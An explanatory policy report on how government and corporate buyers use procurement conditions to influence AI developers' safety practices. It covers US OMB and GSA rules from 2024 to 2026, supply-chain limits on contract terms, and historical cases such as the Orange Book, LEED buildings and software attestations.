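# Procurement requirements as leverage over AI developers: what governments and companies demand when they buy AI

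## How a customer's conditions can change what an AI developer does

Procurement is how an organisation buys goods and services from outside suppliers. In a large purchase, the buyer usually attaches procurement conditions rather than accepting the supplier's standard terms unchanged. These are requirements that a supplier must meet to compete, to score well against rivals, or to keep the contract. A city that buys buses may require a crash rating. A ministry that buys a language model (software that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions and write documents) may insist on reading the developer's test results, or forbid the developer to train later models on the ministry's files.

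A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable AI models, and much of what they do to prevent serious harm depends on their own policies. A buyer has leverage when it can change what a developer does because the developer would lose business by refusing. A customer with enough money at stake might use that leverage to obtain by contract a precaution that no legislature has required, or to have an existing precaution removed. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, describes how the United States has come to set many of its rules for military AI through deals with individual suppliers. She thinks this method is inadequate, partly because a contract binds only those who sign it.

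### The stages of a purchase

Public bodies' buying procedures are the easiest to follow because they are written down. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office to federal agencies, covers the process from identifying what an agency needs to closing the contract. IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, divides public AI purchases into problem definition, planning, solicitation, evaluation and contract execution. In a process like this, a buyer has about five chances to impose or enforce a condition.

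A condition can first act as an entry test, which a supplier passes or fails. For example, a company without the right certificate cannot bid. An entry test takes the buyer little effort to run, but each extra one leaves fewer eligible suppliers and may exclude the best product. During selection, which comes next, meeting a condition earns points that count alongside points for other criteria, so a supplier with weak safety testing can still win on price. OMB tells agencies to try out the proposed systems at this stage as far as practicable, if necessary in a test environment on the government's own network.

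The contract sets out what the supplier owes for as long as the deal lasts, and monitoring shows whether the supplier delivers it. OMB requires terms that let the agency evaluate the system at regular intervals, such as quarterly or twice a year. The customer can ultimately enforce all of these terms by threatening to end the contract. The US government has unusual powers under its standard contracts. Tillipman explains that it can end a deal for its own convenience, while a private company has only the exit rights it negotiated. A contractor who disputes a government order must also usually keep working and claim money afterwards.

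A buyer usually has the most leverage just before it signs, while suppliers are still competing, and less once its staff have arranged their work around one product. Many purchases also skip most of the usual stages of procurement. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems that public institutions buy from vendors, describes how AI features enter existing systems without anyone examining them, through subscriptions, philanthropic donations, and purchases too small to require review.

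### Kinds of condition

Disclosure is the easiest demand for a developer to meet. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to request certain documents from anyone who offers them a language model. These include the acceptable use policy, which contains the supplier's rules on what customers may not do with the product, and a system card or similar document, which describes how the developer trained and tested the model and what the model's limits and safeguards are. A developer that already publishes both can comply by sending links to them.

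An attestation goes a little further, since the supplier signs a statement that it meets a requirement, but nobody outside checks it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for other US agencies, accepts attestations under its contract clause for language models, which took effect in October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a contractor demonstrates compliance through signed statements from its subcontractors, the terms it has passed on to them, and records of its own enquiries.

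A certificate is an outside auditor's statement that an organisation meets a published standard. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues found in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) that US local agencies often treat ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports (audits of a company's controls over customer data) as rough signs of a sound organisation. The agencies have no comparable certificate for a model's behaviour or bias. ISO/IEC 42001, the main certifiable standard for AI, is a management system standard, so an auditor checks how a company sets and follows its own procedures, not how its model performs.

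A buyer that doubts a vendor's documents can run its own tests. OMB wants agencies to use test data that resemble the real work and that the vendor cannot see, so that the vendor cannot prepare for the test in advance. A June 2026 draft of the GSA clause went further. It would have let the government run unannounced automated tests on benchmarks it did not have to reveal beforehand, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Testing requires the most from the buyer, who needs people able to design the tests and read the results. *Fairness Theatre* stresses that public purchasers often lack such people, and that vendors readily cite trade secrets when someone does ask.

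Other conditions concern the model's behaviour. The Unbiased AI Principles, which OMB tells agencies to write into their contracts, call for truthful answers to factual questions and forbid developers to build in partisan judgements. An "any lawful use" term lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the supplier's own policy prohibits, so the supplier may be in breach if its model refuses a lawful request on safety grounds.

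Finally, a buyer may want notice of changes, because a product's underlying model can change while the product keeps its name. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in an update to one of OpenAI's GPT models, which could spread to countless products that other firms have built on it. The June draft of the GSA clause called for 30 days' notice before a contractor replaced or materially changed a model. A developer can meet such a term without delaying a release by keeping the old version running for that customer.

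### Why a condition can stop before it reaches the developer

Few buyers deal only with the developer. GSA's June draft defined four roles, as summarised by the law firm Alston & Bird: a developer designs and trains the model, an operator hosts it and provides access, an integrator adapts it to a particular use, and a service provider delivers the finished application. GSA dropped these definitions from the final clause, but companies do divide the work this way, and one company can hold several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) found about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 public documents about who supplies whom in the industry. Private deals are missing from those documents, so the industry has more supply relationships than the paper shows.

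Suppose a hospital hires an integrator to build an assistant for patient records. The integrator rents a model from a cloud company, which resells it for the developer. The hospital wants the developer to test every new model for dangerous capabilities, but its only contract is with the integrator, so it puts the requirement there. The integrator must then get the same promise from the cloud company, and the cloud company from the developer. At each step up the chain, the firm asking accounts for a smaller share of its supplier's business. If the cloud company will sell only on its standard terms, the integrator can give up the hospital's contract or sign it without that promise and hope that nobody checks.

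The usual legal remedy is a flow-down clause, which requires the main contractor to put a term into its contracts with its own suppliers. This gives the contractor a reason to ask the AI developer to accept the term, but the term doesn't bind the developer until the developer agrees to it.

OMB concedes that when an agency buys AI through a reseller or integrator, what the agency can learn about the model, and whether anyone can change the model for it, depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate. GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, the first draft of the clause, from March 2026, defines a "Service Provider" as a company that supplies the AI system without being a party to the contract, yet it makes the contractor answerable for that company's conduct. Commenting on the revised June draft, Pullin and colleagues object that some AI providers have no contract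 with the government and may not know they are supporting federal work.

GSA requires less in its final text. A contractor must use its best efforts in choosing and overseeing subcontractors, and the flow-down covers firms that both design, develop, deploy or operate the model and handle government data. A developer that hands a finished model to a cloud company and never handles an agency's prompts may therefore fall outside the condition. Nearly everything a developer does to train its next model may also fall outside it.

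Information also gets lost between developers and customers. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not answer some questions about training data because the developer of the underlying model had never told them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same gap among users, who know best what they will do with a system but may be unaware of failures that someone further up the supply chain has already found.

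A buyer that contracts directly with the developer avoids much of this. Tillipman notes that a developer dealing directly with the Defense Department has different leverage from one whose model is part of another contractor's platform. In the second case, a private agreement between the two companies may govern how the military uses the model. Selling through another contractor can protect a developer from the buyer's demands, but can also leave it without a say in how its product is used.

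### Whom a condition protects

Some conditions mainly protect the customer. Under an OMB rule, for example, a vendor may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without consent. OMB also encourages a term requiring the vendor to return to the previous version if an update falls below the agreed standard of performance.

A developer's safety practices are the steps it takes across all its models to prevent serious harm. Before releasing a model, it may test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. It may also protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from thieves who could run the model without safeguards.

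A developer can usually protect one customer's data without changing anyone else's arrangements, but it cannot test a model for dangerous capabilities on behalf of one customer only. This difference between the two groups affects what their conditions cost. The developer pays for the testing once, and any protection that results extends to all its customers and everybody else. Some duties can belong to either group, depending on their wording. For example, a promise to tell the customer about a leak of its files protects that customer, while a promise to report every serious failure of the model to a public authority also protects other people.

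A buyer gains little from preventing harm that falls on outsiders. If a model helps a stranger plan an attack on a water system, a bank that rents the same model for its call centre suffers no more than other firms do, and it would have suffered just as much had it rented a different one. Its purchasing department has good reason to pay for accurate answers and hardly any to pay for tests that protect people it will never deal with. Regulation and liability can change this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the European Union's AI Act, which treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, and the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers of defective software and components liable without proof of fault. A company that sells software built on another firm's model thus has its own reason to ask how the developer tested it. California's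 lawsuit against OpenAI, which *Law at the Speed of AI* also discusses, puts pressure on the developer directly rather than through a customer. A government buyer may also care about harm to the public because protecting the public is its job. Whether it does depends on what its leaders want from AI, however, and the Unbiased AI Principles, which carry out a presidential order, are about truthfulness and neutrality rather than catastrophic misuse.

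### When a developer gives way

A simple test shows how large a threat has to be. Leave everything but money aside, and a developer complies with a condition when

p × m × R > C

Here R is the revenue at stake, m is the profit margin on it, C is the cost of complying over the same period, and p is the chance that the buyer leaves if the developer refuses.

Suppose a buyer spends $500 million, the developer keeps 40% of that as profit, and the developer sees a 10% chance of losing the customer if it refuses the buyer's conditions. Refusal then has an expected cost of 0.10 × 0.40 × $500 million, or $20 million. That is enough to justify a $15 million testing programme, but far too little to justify delaying a release if the delay would cost $60 million. The developer would have to put the chance of losing the customer above 30% for the delay to be worthwhile, compared with 7.5% for the testing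 programme.

So a great deal depends on p, and a buyer cannot raise it just by sounding stern. The threat is credible only if the buyer values the practice above its switching cost plus any price premium the new supplier charges. Switching cost is what the buyer loses in money, time and performance by moving. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how applications built around one model's quirks become expensive to move to another. If moving would cost the buyer in the example $30 million, and protection against harm to outsiders is worth $2 million to it, a developer that knows both figures can safely refuse. OMB's contract terms against lock-in, such as portable data and transparent prices, make leaving cheaper and so make every other demand more credible, even though they don't address dangerous capabilities themselves.

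The buyer also needs another supplier to turn to. If no rival offers the practice the buyer wants, leaving means doing without a comparable model. Buyers who want a safeguard weakened face this problem less often, because they need only one willing competitor. Tillipman quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling his staff that he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

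Buyers have more leverage when several make the same demand. If five buyers like the one above do so, the developer risks losing $100 million, and the $60 million delay becomes the cheaper choice. The developer bears the cost of the delay only once, however many customers ask for it. This advantage is lost if the five ask for different things, each with its own cost. Each buyer would also prefer that the others make the threat, because a buyer that leaves pays for its own move but shares the benefit with everyone.

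C is the cost of whatever satisfies the buyer, which may be much less than the cost of the practice the buyer had in mind. If the buyer accepts a signed form, C is only the cost of filling it in.

The test leaves out several considerations. A developer may accept a condition that loses it money to protect its reputation with the public or its own staff, or refuse one that would cost little because it expects other customers to ask for the same. It may also keep a limit on use no matter how much a customer offers. A government can also retaliate in ways that no ordinary customer can. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on use, the Pentagon removed the company from its supply chain, and a federal appeals court backed the decision, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. A developer that expects such retaliation will consider far more than the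 loss of one contract when deciding whether to refuse.

Outsiders can rarely observe p, m or C in a real negotiation, but they can often find out what passed between the buyer and the developer. In any case, they can use that to ask what the buyer demanded, whether the demand covered the developer's safety practices or only the buyer's own protection, and how anyone checked that it was met. They can also ask whether anyone paid more, waited longer or switched suppliers to get it.

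## Earlier attempts to buy safety: secure computers, green buildings and software attestations

Governments tried to change industries through their purchases long before they bought language models. In 1983 the US Defense Department published criteria for rating the security of commercial computers, but computer makers mostly declined to build the highly secure systems it wanted. In the 2000s some California cities began to require green construction for the buildings they owned, and private builders followed. In 2022 the White House told federal agencies to use software only if the producer had signed a statement about its development practices. The White House withdrew that rule before anyone had shown whether it worked.

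### Secure computers and the Orange Book

By 1970 the US Air Force wanted people without security clearances to use computers that also held classified files. A Defense Department task force had concluded that no existing technology could protect the files from those users. In 1972 a panel of experts put the cost of doing without a secure system at $100 million a year. The panel expected the government to fund the research, write a specification and invite bids.

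In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) remarks that the panel hardly considered the commercial computer industry, which treated the government's wishes as only one factor in its plans. Lipner reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later led Microsoft's programme for secure software development, so he knows the vendors' side well. He relies on public records and participants' accounts rather than internal government files.

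In the late 1970s the Defense Department decided to stop commissioning secure computers and instead publish criteria and rate the products that vendors were already selling to everyone. The criteria, known as the Orange Book, appeared in August 1983, and a new centre inside the National Security Agency carried out the evaluations.

The Orange Book had seven classes. D meant minimal protection. In C1 and C2, users could decide who else might read their files, and C2 added stricter controls, including a record of who had used what. From B1 upwards, the system itself had to label files and enforce the rules, whatever its users wanted. For example, a program that had read a Top Secret file could not copy the contents into a file open to people with a lower clearance. B2 and B3 required a more rigorous internal structure. A1, the highest class, required a formally verified design, meaning one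 shown mathematically to obey the security rules.

The centre expected vendors to earn a C2 rating quickly, move on to B1, which its staff called "training wheels", and then compete in the higher classes, where it thought the important work was.

Vendors soon found the ratings harder to earn than expected. An early draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to files on mainframes, as a likely C2 product. In 1984 it received only C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that a new file would be free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this safeguard would slow the machine too much. A competing product, ACF2, included the safeguard and earned C2 at about the same time.

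Disputes over wording added to the cost. The people who wrote the Orange Book had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, but other people did the evaluations. Vendors and evaluators argued over which parts of a system the rules covered, and an online forum for such questions gathered more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. By the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the written criteria required little at those levels. Vendors hired staff or contractors to produce documents that their own engineers did not use. Lipner gives no average price or duration for an evaluation. Vendors could hardly have predicted what theirs would cost or how long it would take, since the evaluators had the final say on what the criteria meant. Several vendors also repeated the process for later versions of the same product.

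Sales were too low to persuade vendors to put up with all this. By 1990, vendors had completed 12 evaluations at C2, but only three products had reached B1 and only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers, then stopped marketing it and gave it away to a security consultancy. Digital Equipment Corporation, one of the large computer makers of the time, cancelled the evaluation of its high-security system in 1990 because the market was too small. No other major vendor had a system of that kind under evaluation.

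Commercial customers had no use for mandatory controls, since few companies sort their staff by security clearance. Even military users struggled with them. In a trial by the Naval Research Laboratory, an email system built on the standard security model proved almost unusable. Designers could make such systems practical by exempting certain trusted programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the guarantee. *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997), a history of these efforts, adds that designers could not in practice eliminate covert channels, the side effects through which one program can leak information to another. Schaefer points out in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the criteria's seven classes addressed standalone computers, but customers were connecting theirs to networks.

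The government then set a more modest goal. The *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), issued by NTISSC, a federal committee on information security, set a minimum level of protection for the computer systems of executive agencies and their contractors. According to Lipner, agencies that handled national security information had to use C2 systems, a requirement promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92".

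The push for C2 ratings worked better. Lipner counts 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations and a few databases and network components. Of these, 32 were at C2, 28 at B1 and only 15 at B2 or above. No year before 1994 had more than six evaluations, but 1994 had 17, two years after the date in the slogan. Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems, and eventually government customers could hardly buy one without a C2 rating. The features that C2 required are common today, though Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

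He is more critical of the programme as a whole, judging that the government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products and that neither commercial nor government customers valued the changes it asked for. Detailed evaluation also did not make products noticeably harder to break into. In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial software, and products evaluated under the international successor to the Orange Book fared no better than others. In 2014 the American body that ran that scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not provide enough security to justify their cost.

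Digital could cancel a high-security system and go on selling its ordinary ones, whereas an AI developer's safety tests cover the model it sells to everyone. The developer therefore has no separate safe product that can fail for lack of buyers, but a delay caused by the tests holds up its whole business. AI evaluators also have no definition of a safe model as settled as the Orange Book evaluators' theory of a secure computer, even though those evaluators argued over the details.

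### Green buildings in California

A government that buys too little to change a market by itself might still lead private buyers to demand the same things it does. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, tested this with rules that cities had adopted for their own buildings. Most of the rules required LEED certification, which the nonprofit US Green Building Council launched in 1998. A building earns points for features ranging from bike racks to the clean-up of polluted land, and more points bring a higher grade.

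Simcoe and Toffel had data on 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities that adopt green rules tend to be larger, richer and more environmentally minded than others, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of the rules. They therefore compared 26 adopting cities with 180 others that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered cars, a measure of residents' environmental preferences. The two groups were also similar in income, education and voting on environmental questions. Simcoe and Toffel left out the state's four largest cities, which had no suitable match, and did not count cities as adopters if they also imposed green standards on private builders.

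The cities followed their own rules. For each year of a policy, they registered about 0.56 more government buildings for LEED than the matched cities did. Private developers, who were not bound by the rules, also registered more buildings, and more architects, contractors and other professionals passed the LEED exam. The same happened on a smaller scale in neighbouring cities without such a rule.

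| Extra activity for each year of a policy | Adopting cities | Neighbouring cities |
|---|---|---|
| Private buildings registered for LEED | 2.1 (about 30%) | 0.15 (12%) |
| Newly accredited professionals | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (10%) |

The percentages compare one year's extra activity with the average total that cities in the sample accumulated over the whole period. NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, which summarises an earlier draft, reports a much larger effect, that LEED spread nearly twice as fast in adopting cities. The later estimate of 30% is the one to use.

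Even that figure is less secure than it looks, because it comes from comparing different cities with one another. When Simcoe and Toffel compared the same cities before and after adoption, private registrations still grew faster in adopting cities, but the difference was not statistically significant. The neighbouring cities, a larger group, did show a significant increase. Favourable treatment of green projects by the local permit office is unlikely to explain that increase, because officials there had no green policy of their own to promote. However, professionals in the neighbouring cities were already gaining accreditation faster than those elsewhere before the rules took effect, which Simcoe and Toffel suggest may be due to public debate ahead of the vote.

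They considered several ways a rule for city halls and libraries could influence private offices. If the rule mainly made people aware of LEED, the effect should have been stronger in greener cities, where more people were ready to pay for it, but it was not. If the rule worked by making existing suppliers cheaper, the effect should have been stronger in small cities, where suppliers face less competition, but it was not stronger there either.

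Simcoe and Toffel favour an explanation based on expertise. Developers hesitate to plan a green building when few local architects and contractors know the LEED standard, and these professionals hesitate to learn it when few developers ask for it. A city that commits to LEED guarantees some work, so professionals take the LEED exam, and private developers can then hire them.

To test each half of this story, Simcoe and Toffel used changes in one group that the other had not caused. For the supply of professionals, they used policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away, which could raise the number of professionals in the region but should not have otherwise affected local developers. Where those policies had increased the supply, developers registered more buildings. Each private registration also led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city. Both effects have to exist if developers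 and professionals were waiting for each other, although Simcoe and Toffel acknowledge that the effects do not prove this was happening.

LEED also paid for itself, at least in part. The extra design work and paperwork cost roughly $30,000 for a typical project, and Simcoe and Toffel cite studies in which certified buildings earned 3% to 5% more rent. Government also accounted for about 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results to markets where government buys little, the standard is already mature, or buyers gain few direct benefits. They measured how many buildings developers registered, but not how much energy those buildings saved.

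The most likely parallel in AI is the supply of outside auditors. Auditing firms have little reason to train people to examine developers' safety tests until someone demands such audits, and a government that required them for its own purchases could give these firms their first steady work. The rest of the comparison is weak. A landlord can advertise a LEED plaque and charge more rent, but a company that rents a language model seldom benefits in this way from the developer's safety work. Construction also involves thousands of local firms, and a city can win over a few at a time. Only a handful of developers make the most capable AI models, and if they refuse audits, a larger supply of auditors won't help.

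### Signed statements about software

In May 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies to buy software from suppliers that followed secure development practices. As director of OMB, Young (2022) put the order into effect with memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*, which allowed agencies to use new or substantially updated software only if its producer attested to those practices.

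GSA's *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024) is one agency's version of the form. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, attests that the company consistently protects and monitors the systems on which it builds its software, requires more than a password to enter them, tracks where its code comes from, checks for security flaws before each release, and deals with flaws that outsiders report. The signer attests only "to the best of my knowledge", and the company need only make a "good-faith effort" to keep its sources of code trustworthy. A wilfully false statement could be a crime. The government estimated that the form would take three hours and 20 minutes to complete.

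This condition reached further into a supplier's own work than most. It concerned how a company developed its software, and one signed form could cover everything the company made. An AI developer that sold a chatbot directly to an agency would have had to sign the form, and some of the precautions it required also help protect model weights from theft. But the form does not mention weights, training or tests of what a model can do.

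The attestation requirement also applied only to the seller of the finished product. *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023) confirmed that agencies did not need attestations from the producers of components inside that product, so a developer whose model ran inside another company's application could probably have avoided signing. The update also exempted free software such as web browsers, on the grounds that users have no chance to negotiate with the producer.

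Nobody outside the company routinely checked whether a statement was true. A supplier could submit an approved assessor's report instead of signing, and agencies could require one for critical software, but a signature met the minimum requirement. A supplier that could not attest to every practice could list the gaps, explain how it limited the risk and submit a plan to close them. Under the 2023 update, the agency had to stop using the software if it found these documents unsatisfactory. If it found them satisfactory, it could keep using the software but had to ask OMB for an extension.

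Agencies originally had until June 11, 2023 to collect statements for critical software, but OMB postponed that deadline on June 9. The new deadlines depended on when a common form was approved. The form seems to have been approved on March 8, 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software Developments* (2024). Agencies would then have had until June 2024 for critical software and September 2024 for the rest.

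In his last week in office, Biden issued an executive order that conceded the weakness of unchecked promises. The order noted that some suppliers had committed to security practices but still left well-known, exploitable flaws unfixed (Federal Register, 2025). It called for suppliers to send their statements and supporting evidence to CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, which would continuously check a sample. The White House's cyber director would publish the results, naming the suppliers, and could refer failures to the Attorney General.

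President Trump cancelled this plan on June 6, 2025. His fact sheet, quoted in GovCIO Media's *Trump Overhauls Federal Cybersecurity with New Executive Order*, criticised "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". The cancelled order was meant to fix perceived weaknesses in self-attestation, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* explained at the time. Three changes to the federal purchasing rules were still pending, and they would have given secure development a stronger legal basis.

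On January 23, 2026, OMB withdrew the attestation requirement itself. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) repeated the charge that the process was unproven and burdensome. He also argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from designing requirements to suit their own risks, and ignored insecure hardware.

His memorandum contains no figures to support these claims. The word "unproven" is fair, since nobody had shown that the statements made software safer, but the administration had cancelled the checks that might have shown whether they did. The point about hardware is as good a reason to extend the requirement as to end it. The complaint about compliance is harder to dismiss, because a company can complete a form without changing anything.

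Agencies may still use the form or ask for a list of a product's components. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for sellers now that each agency can decide for itself. The change also weakens the government's bargaining power, because a supplier that refuses one agency's request no longer risks all its federal business.

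Attestation works better for secure software development than for AI safety. A company knows whether its engineers need more than a password to log in, but an AI developer may sincerely believe that its tests would reveal a dangerous capability and be wrong. The buyer therefore learns less from the developer's signature, even an honest one. The same objection applies to GSA's clause for language models where it relies on signed statements about a model's behaviour.

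### Why the outcomes differed

A rule had little effect unless the buyer acted on it. California's cities registered their own buildings, so architects could expect work. The Defense Department spent years rating computers before it required agencies to buy rated ones, and even then it required only class C2. It never created enough demand for the higher classes, which it had wanted most. The attestation rule required an agency to stop using software whose producer would neither sign the attestation nor offer an acceptable plan. But an agency that runs on one company's products cannot drop them in a few months, as large suppliers surely knew.

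The compliant product also had to be one that people would have bought anyway. A C2 operating system was usually the vendor's standard product, so agencies gave up little by insisting on it. A B2 system was often a separate product with awkward controls, in a market moving towards networks. A LEED building could do whatever an ordinary building did. Attestations did not delay products, because a signature also covered future versions unless the supplier reported a change in its practices. An AI buyer is less able to demand safety without giving something up. If a developer holds a model back for months of extra testing, a rival may release a comparable model in the meantime, so customers can see what they are missing.

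Private demand mattered most where compliance was expensive. Vendors added C2 features despite weak commercial demand because the features cost fairly little and the government insisted on them. Mandatory controls cost far more, and the government market for them was small, with no private market to make up the difference. Green buildings had private demand from the start, since tenants paid higher rents for them. Software attestations had little chance of creating private demand because many stayed in government files, where private customers could not use them to compare suppliers. Biden's plan to publish the results of CISA's checks would have made that comparison possible.

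Tests for dangerous capabilities, like the Orange Book's higher classes, are expensive and bring little benefit to most private customers. A government that wanted these tests would have to insist on them for longer than the Defense Department did, or find private buyers with their own reason to ask for them, such as an insurer's terms or the threat of a lawsuit.

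## The US budget office's rules for buying AI, 2024 to 2026

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees federal agencies' spending and management. Besides the software attestation rule, it has issued three memos on buying AI. Shalanda Young, the director under President Biden, signed the first, M-24-18, in September 2024. Russell Vought, the director under President Trump, replaced it with M-25-22 in April 2025 and added M-26-04 that December. Young wanted vendors of general-purpose chatbots to hand over safety test results. Vought dropped that demand in M-25-22 and added one for political neutrality in M-26-04.

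### How a memo to agencies reaches a vendor

An OMB memo is an instruction to the heads of agencies. Young (2024), in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, states in a footnote that M-24-18 governs only agencies' own purchases and creates no rights or obligations for contractors or the public. A requirement binds a vendor only when an agency writes it into a contract that the vendor signs. If the agency leaves it out, an outside group would probably struggle to enforce the memo in court.

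Agencies also have some freedom in how they follow a memo, because OMB uses "must" for some instructions and "should" for others, and often adds "where practicable". For example, Young told agencies they must obtain the results of a chatbot's safety tests, but only encouraged them to ask for results on weapons.

M-24-18 and M-25-22 do not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI that forms part of a national security system. They also exclude common commercial products that contain some AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. The table sorts the main demands in all three memos by what they protect.

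| | M-24-18 (September 2024) | M-25-22 (April 2025) | M-26-04 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | No training of commercial models on agency data without consent | Same rule for non-public data | Nothing new |
| Reliability | Agency tests on data the vendor cannot see; reports of serious failures, normally within 72 hours | Agency tests on data the vendor cannot see | Truthful answers to factual questions; accuracy scores if the agency asks |
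| Competition | Portable data and models; open pricing | Much the same, plus a preference for American AI | Nothing new |
| Political neutrality | None | None | No hidden partisan slant; results of bias tests if the agency asks |
| Developer safety practices | Records of training, safety tests and fixes | None | A system card, which may describe them |

### What Young wanted vendors to reveal

Young attached her most demanding terms to AI that an agency buys for general purposes, such as a chatbot for staff in several offices. Contracts had to require the vendor to document how the developer trained the model, including the data and computing power it used. The vendor also had to supply the results of tests before and after release, of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and of any relevant tests by outsiders. It had to explain what it had done about the problems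 these tests found. The documents had to be detailed enough for the agency to understand how the testers reached their conclusions and, if practical, to repeat the tests.

Agencies could choose which risks the documents had to cover. Young suggested nine, beginning with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Test reports from the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, could count towards the requirement.

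These terms covered developers' safety practices. Young also asked for public documentation where feasible, so a hospital or bank could have read the results without negotiating for them. But she set no safety standard that a model had to meet. Agencies considered safety alongside cost and performance when comparing products.

M-24-18 also set terms for systems that could affect people's rights or safety. As far as practicable, contracts had to require the vendor to report serious failures within 72 hours, or on another schedule suited to the severity of the failure. This applied only to the system the agency had bought, so a vendor did not have to report that the same model had failed dangerously for another customer. Where appropriate, the vendor also had to provide the results of discrimination tests. That requirement fits none of the table's groups because it protects the people an agency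 makes decisions about.

Few contracts, if any, can have included the chatbot terms, which applied to requests for bids and contract extensions from March 23, 2025, 180 days after the memo. Vought replaced the memo eleven days later. Agencies also had good reason to wait, because Trump had ordered OMB in January to revise the memo to fit his policy of American dominance in AI (Akin Gump, *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, 2025). Young had set an earlier date, December 1, 2024, for systems affecting rights or safety. Even so, no one found out whether the leading developers would hand over their red-team results to keep federal business.

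### What Vought kept in April 2025

Vought kept most of the terms that protect an agency as a customer, including its control over its data, its right to test the product and its ability to switch suppliers. He removed the requirements for red-team results, records of how a general-purpose model was trained, and quick reports of serious failures. He also removed a requirement that vendors use best practices to stop a model from producing illegal or violent content, including sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented to them.

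M-25-22 still calls for documents when an agency plans a "high-impact" use, in which the AI's output will be the main basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, benefits or safety. The vendor must then supply enough information for the agency to assess that use. A developer can do this without revealing anything about dangerous capabilities unrelated to the agency's work.

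Some of the surviving terms became weaker. M-24-18 required agencies to make vendors give notice before adding new AI features to a product, but agencies now only have to consider requiring it. M-24-18 also barred contracts from preventing an agency from disclosing its test results. Under M-25-22, a contract only has to let the agency share results internally, so a vendor can insist on withholding them from the public and other buyers.

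Vought also made it government policy to buy as much American-made AI as the law allows. This gives an agency fewer other vendors to turn to when one refuses a condition, although the leading developers are already American.

The administration justifies asking less of vendors by arguing that the old process kept useful technology out of government. In a White House (2025) announcement of the new policies, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". OMB adds that clear requirements make it easier for vendors to offer their best products and that competition lowers the cost to taxpayers. Paperwork can discourage a small company that has never sold to the government, but the argument is weaker for large developers, which already test their models and can send the same results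 to every agency. Young's chatbot terms cannot have done much to slow adoption either, because they applied for only eleven days.

The switch also left a gap of almost six months in which an agency could start a new purchase of AI without applying either memo's contract terms. Vought cancelled M-24-18 immediately, but the terms in his replacement memo applied only to requests for bids issued on or after September 30, 2025.

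### Truth and neutrality

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and OMB's instructions for carrying it out are in M-26-04. The order sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a language model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars it from slanting its answers in favour of an ideology. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as an example of such an ideology, but OMB left that example out of its version of the principle.

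The neutrality principle allows a developer to build in a partisan judgement only if the user's prompt calls for it or the user can readily see it. A vendor accused of bias could therefore comply by disclosing the judgement rather than removing it.

An agency that wants to buy a language model must ask the vendor for four things:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- material that helps people use the product properly, such as a tutorial or developer guide
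- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

A general email inbox is enough for user reports, and most vendors will already have customer guides. OMB sets no minimum content for the card.

The agency may then ask for more information if it needs it to judge whether the model follows the principles, for instance because the public will use the model. It can request the developer's standing instructions to the model, the methods and results of bias tests, and accuracy scores. It can also ask what training took place abroad and what the developer changed to comply with another government's regulations. OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights.

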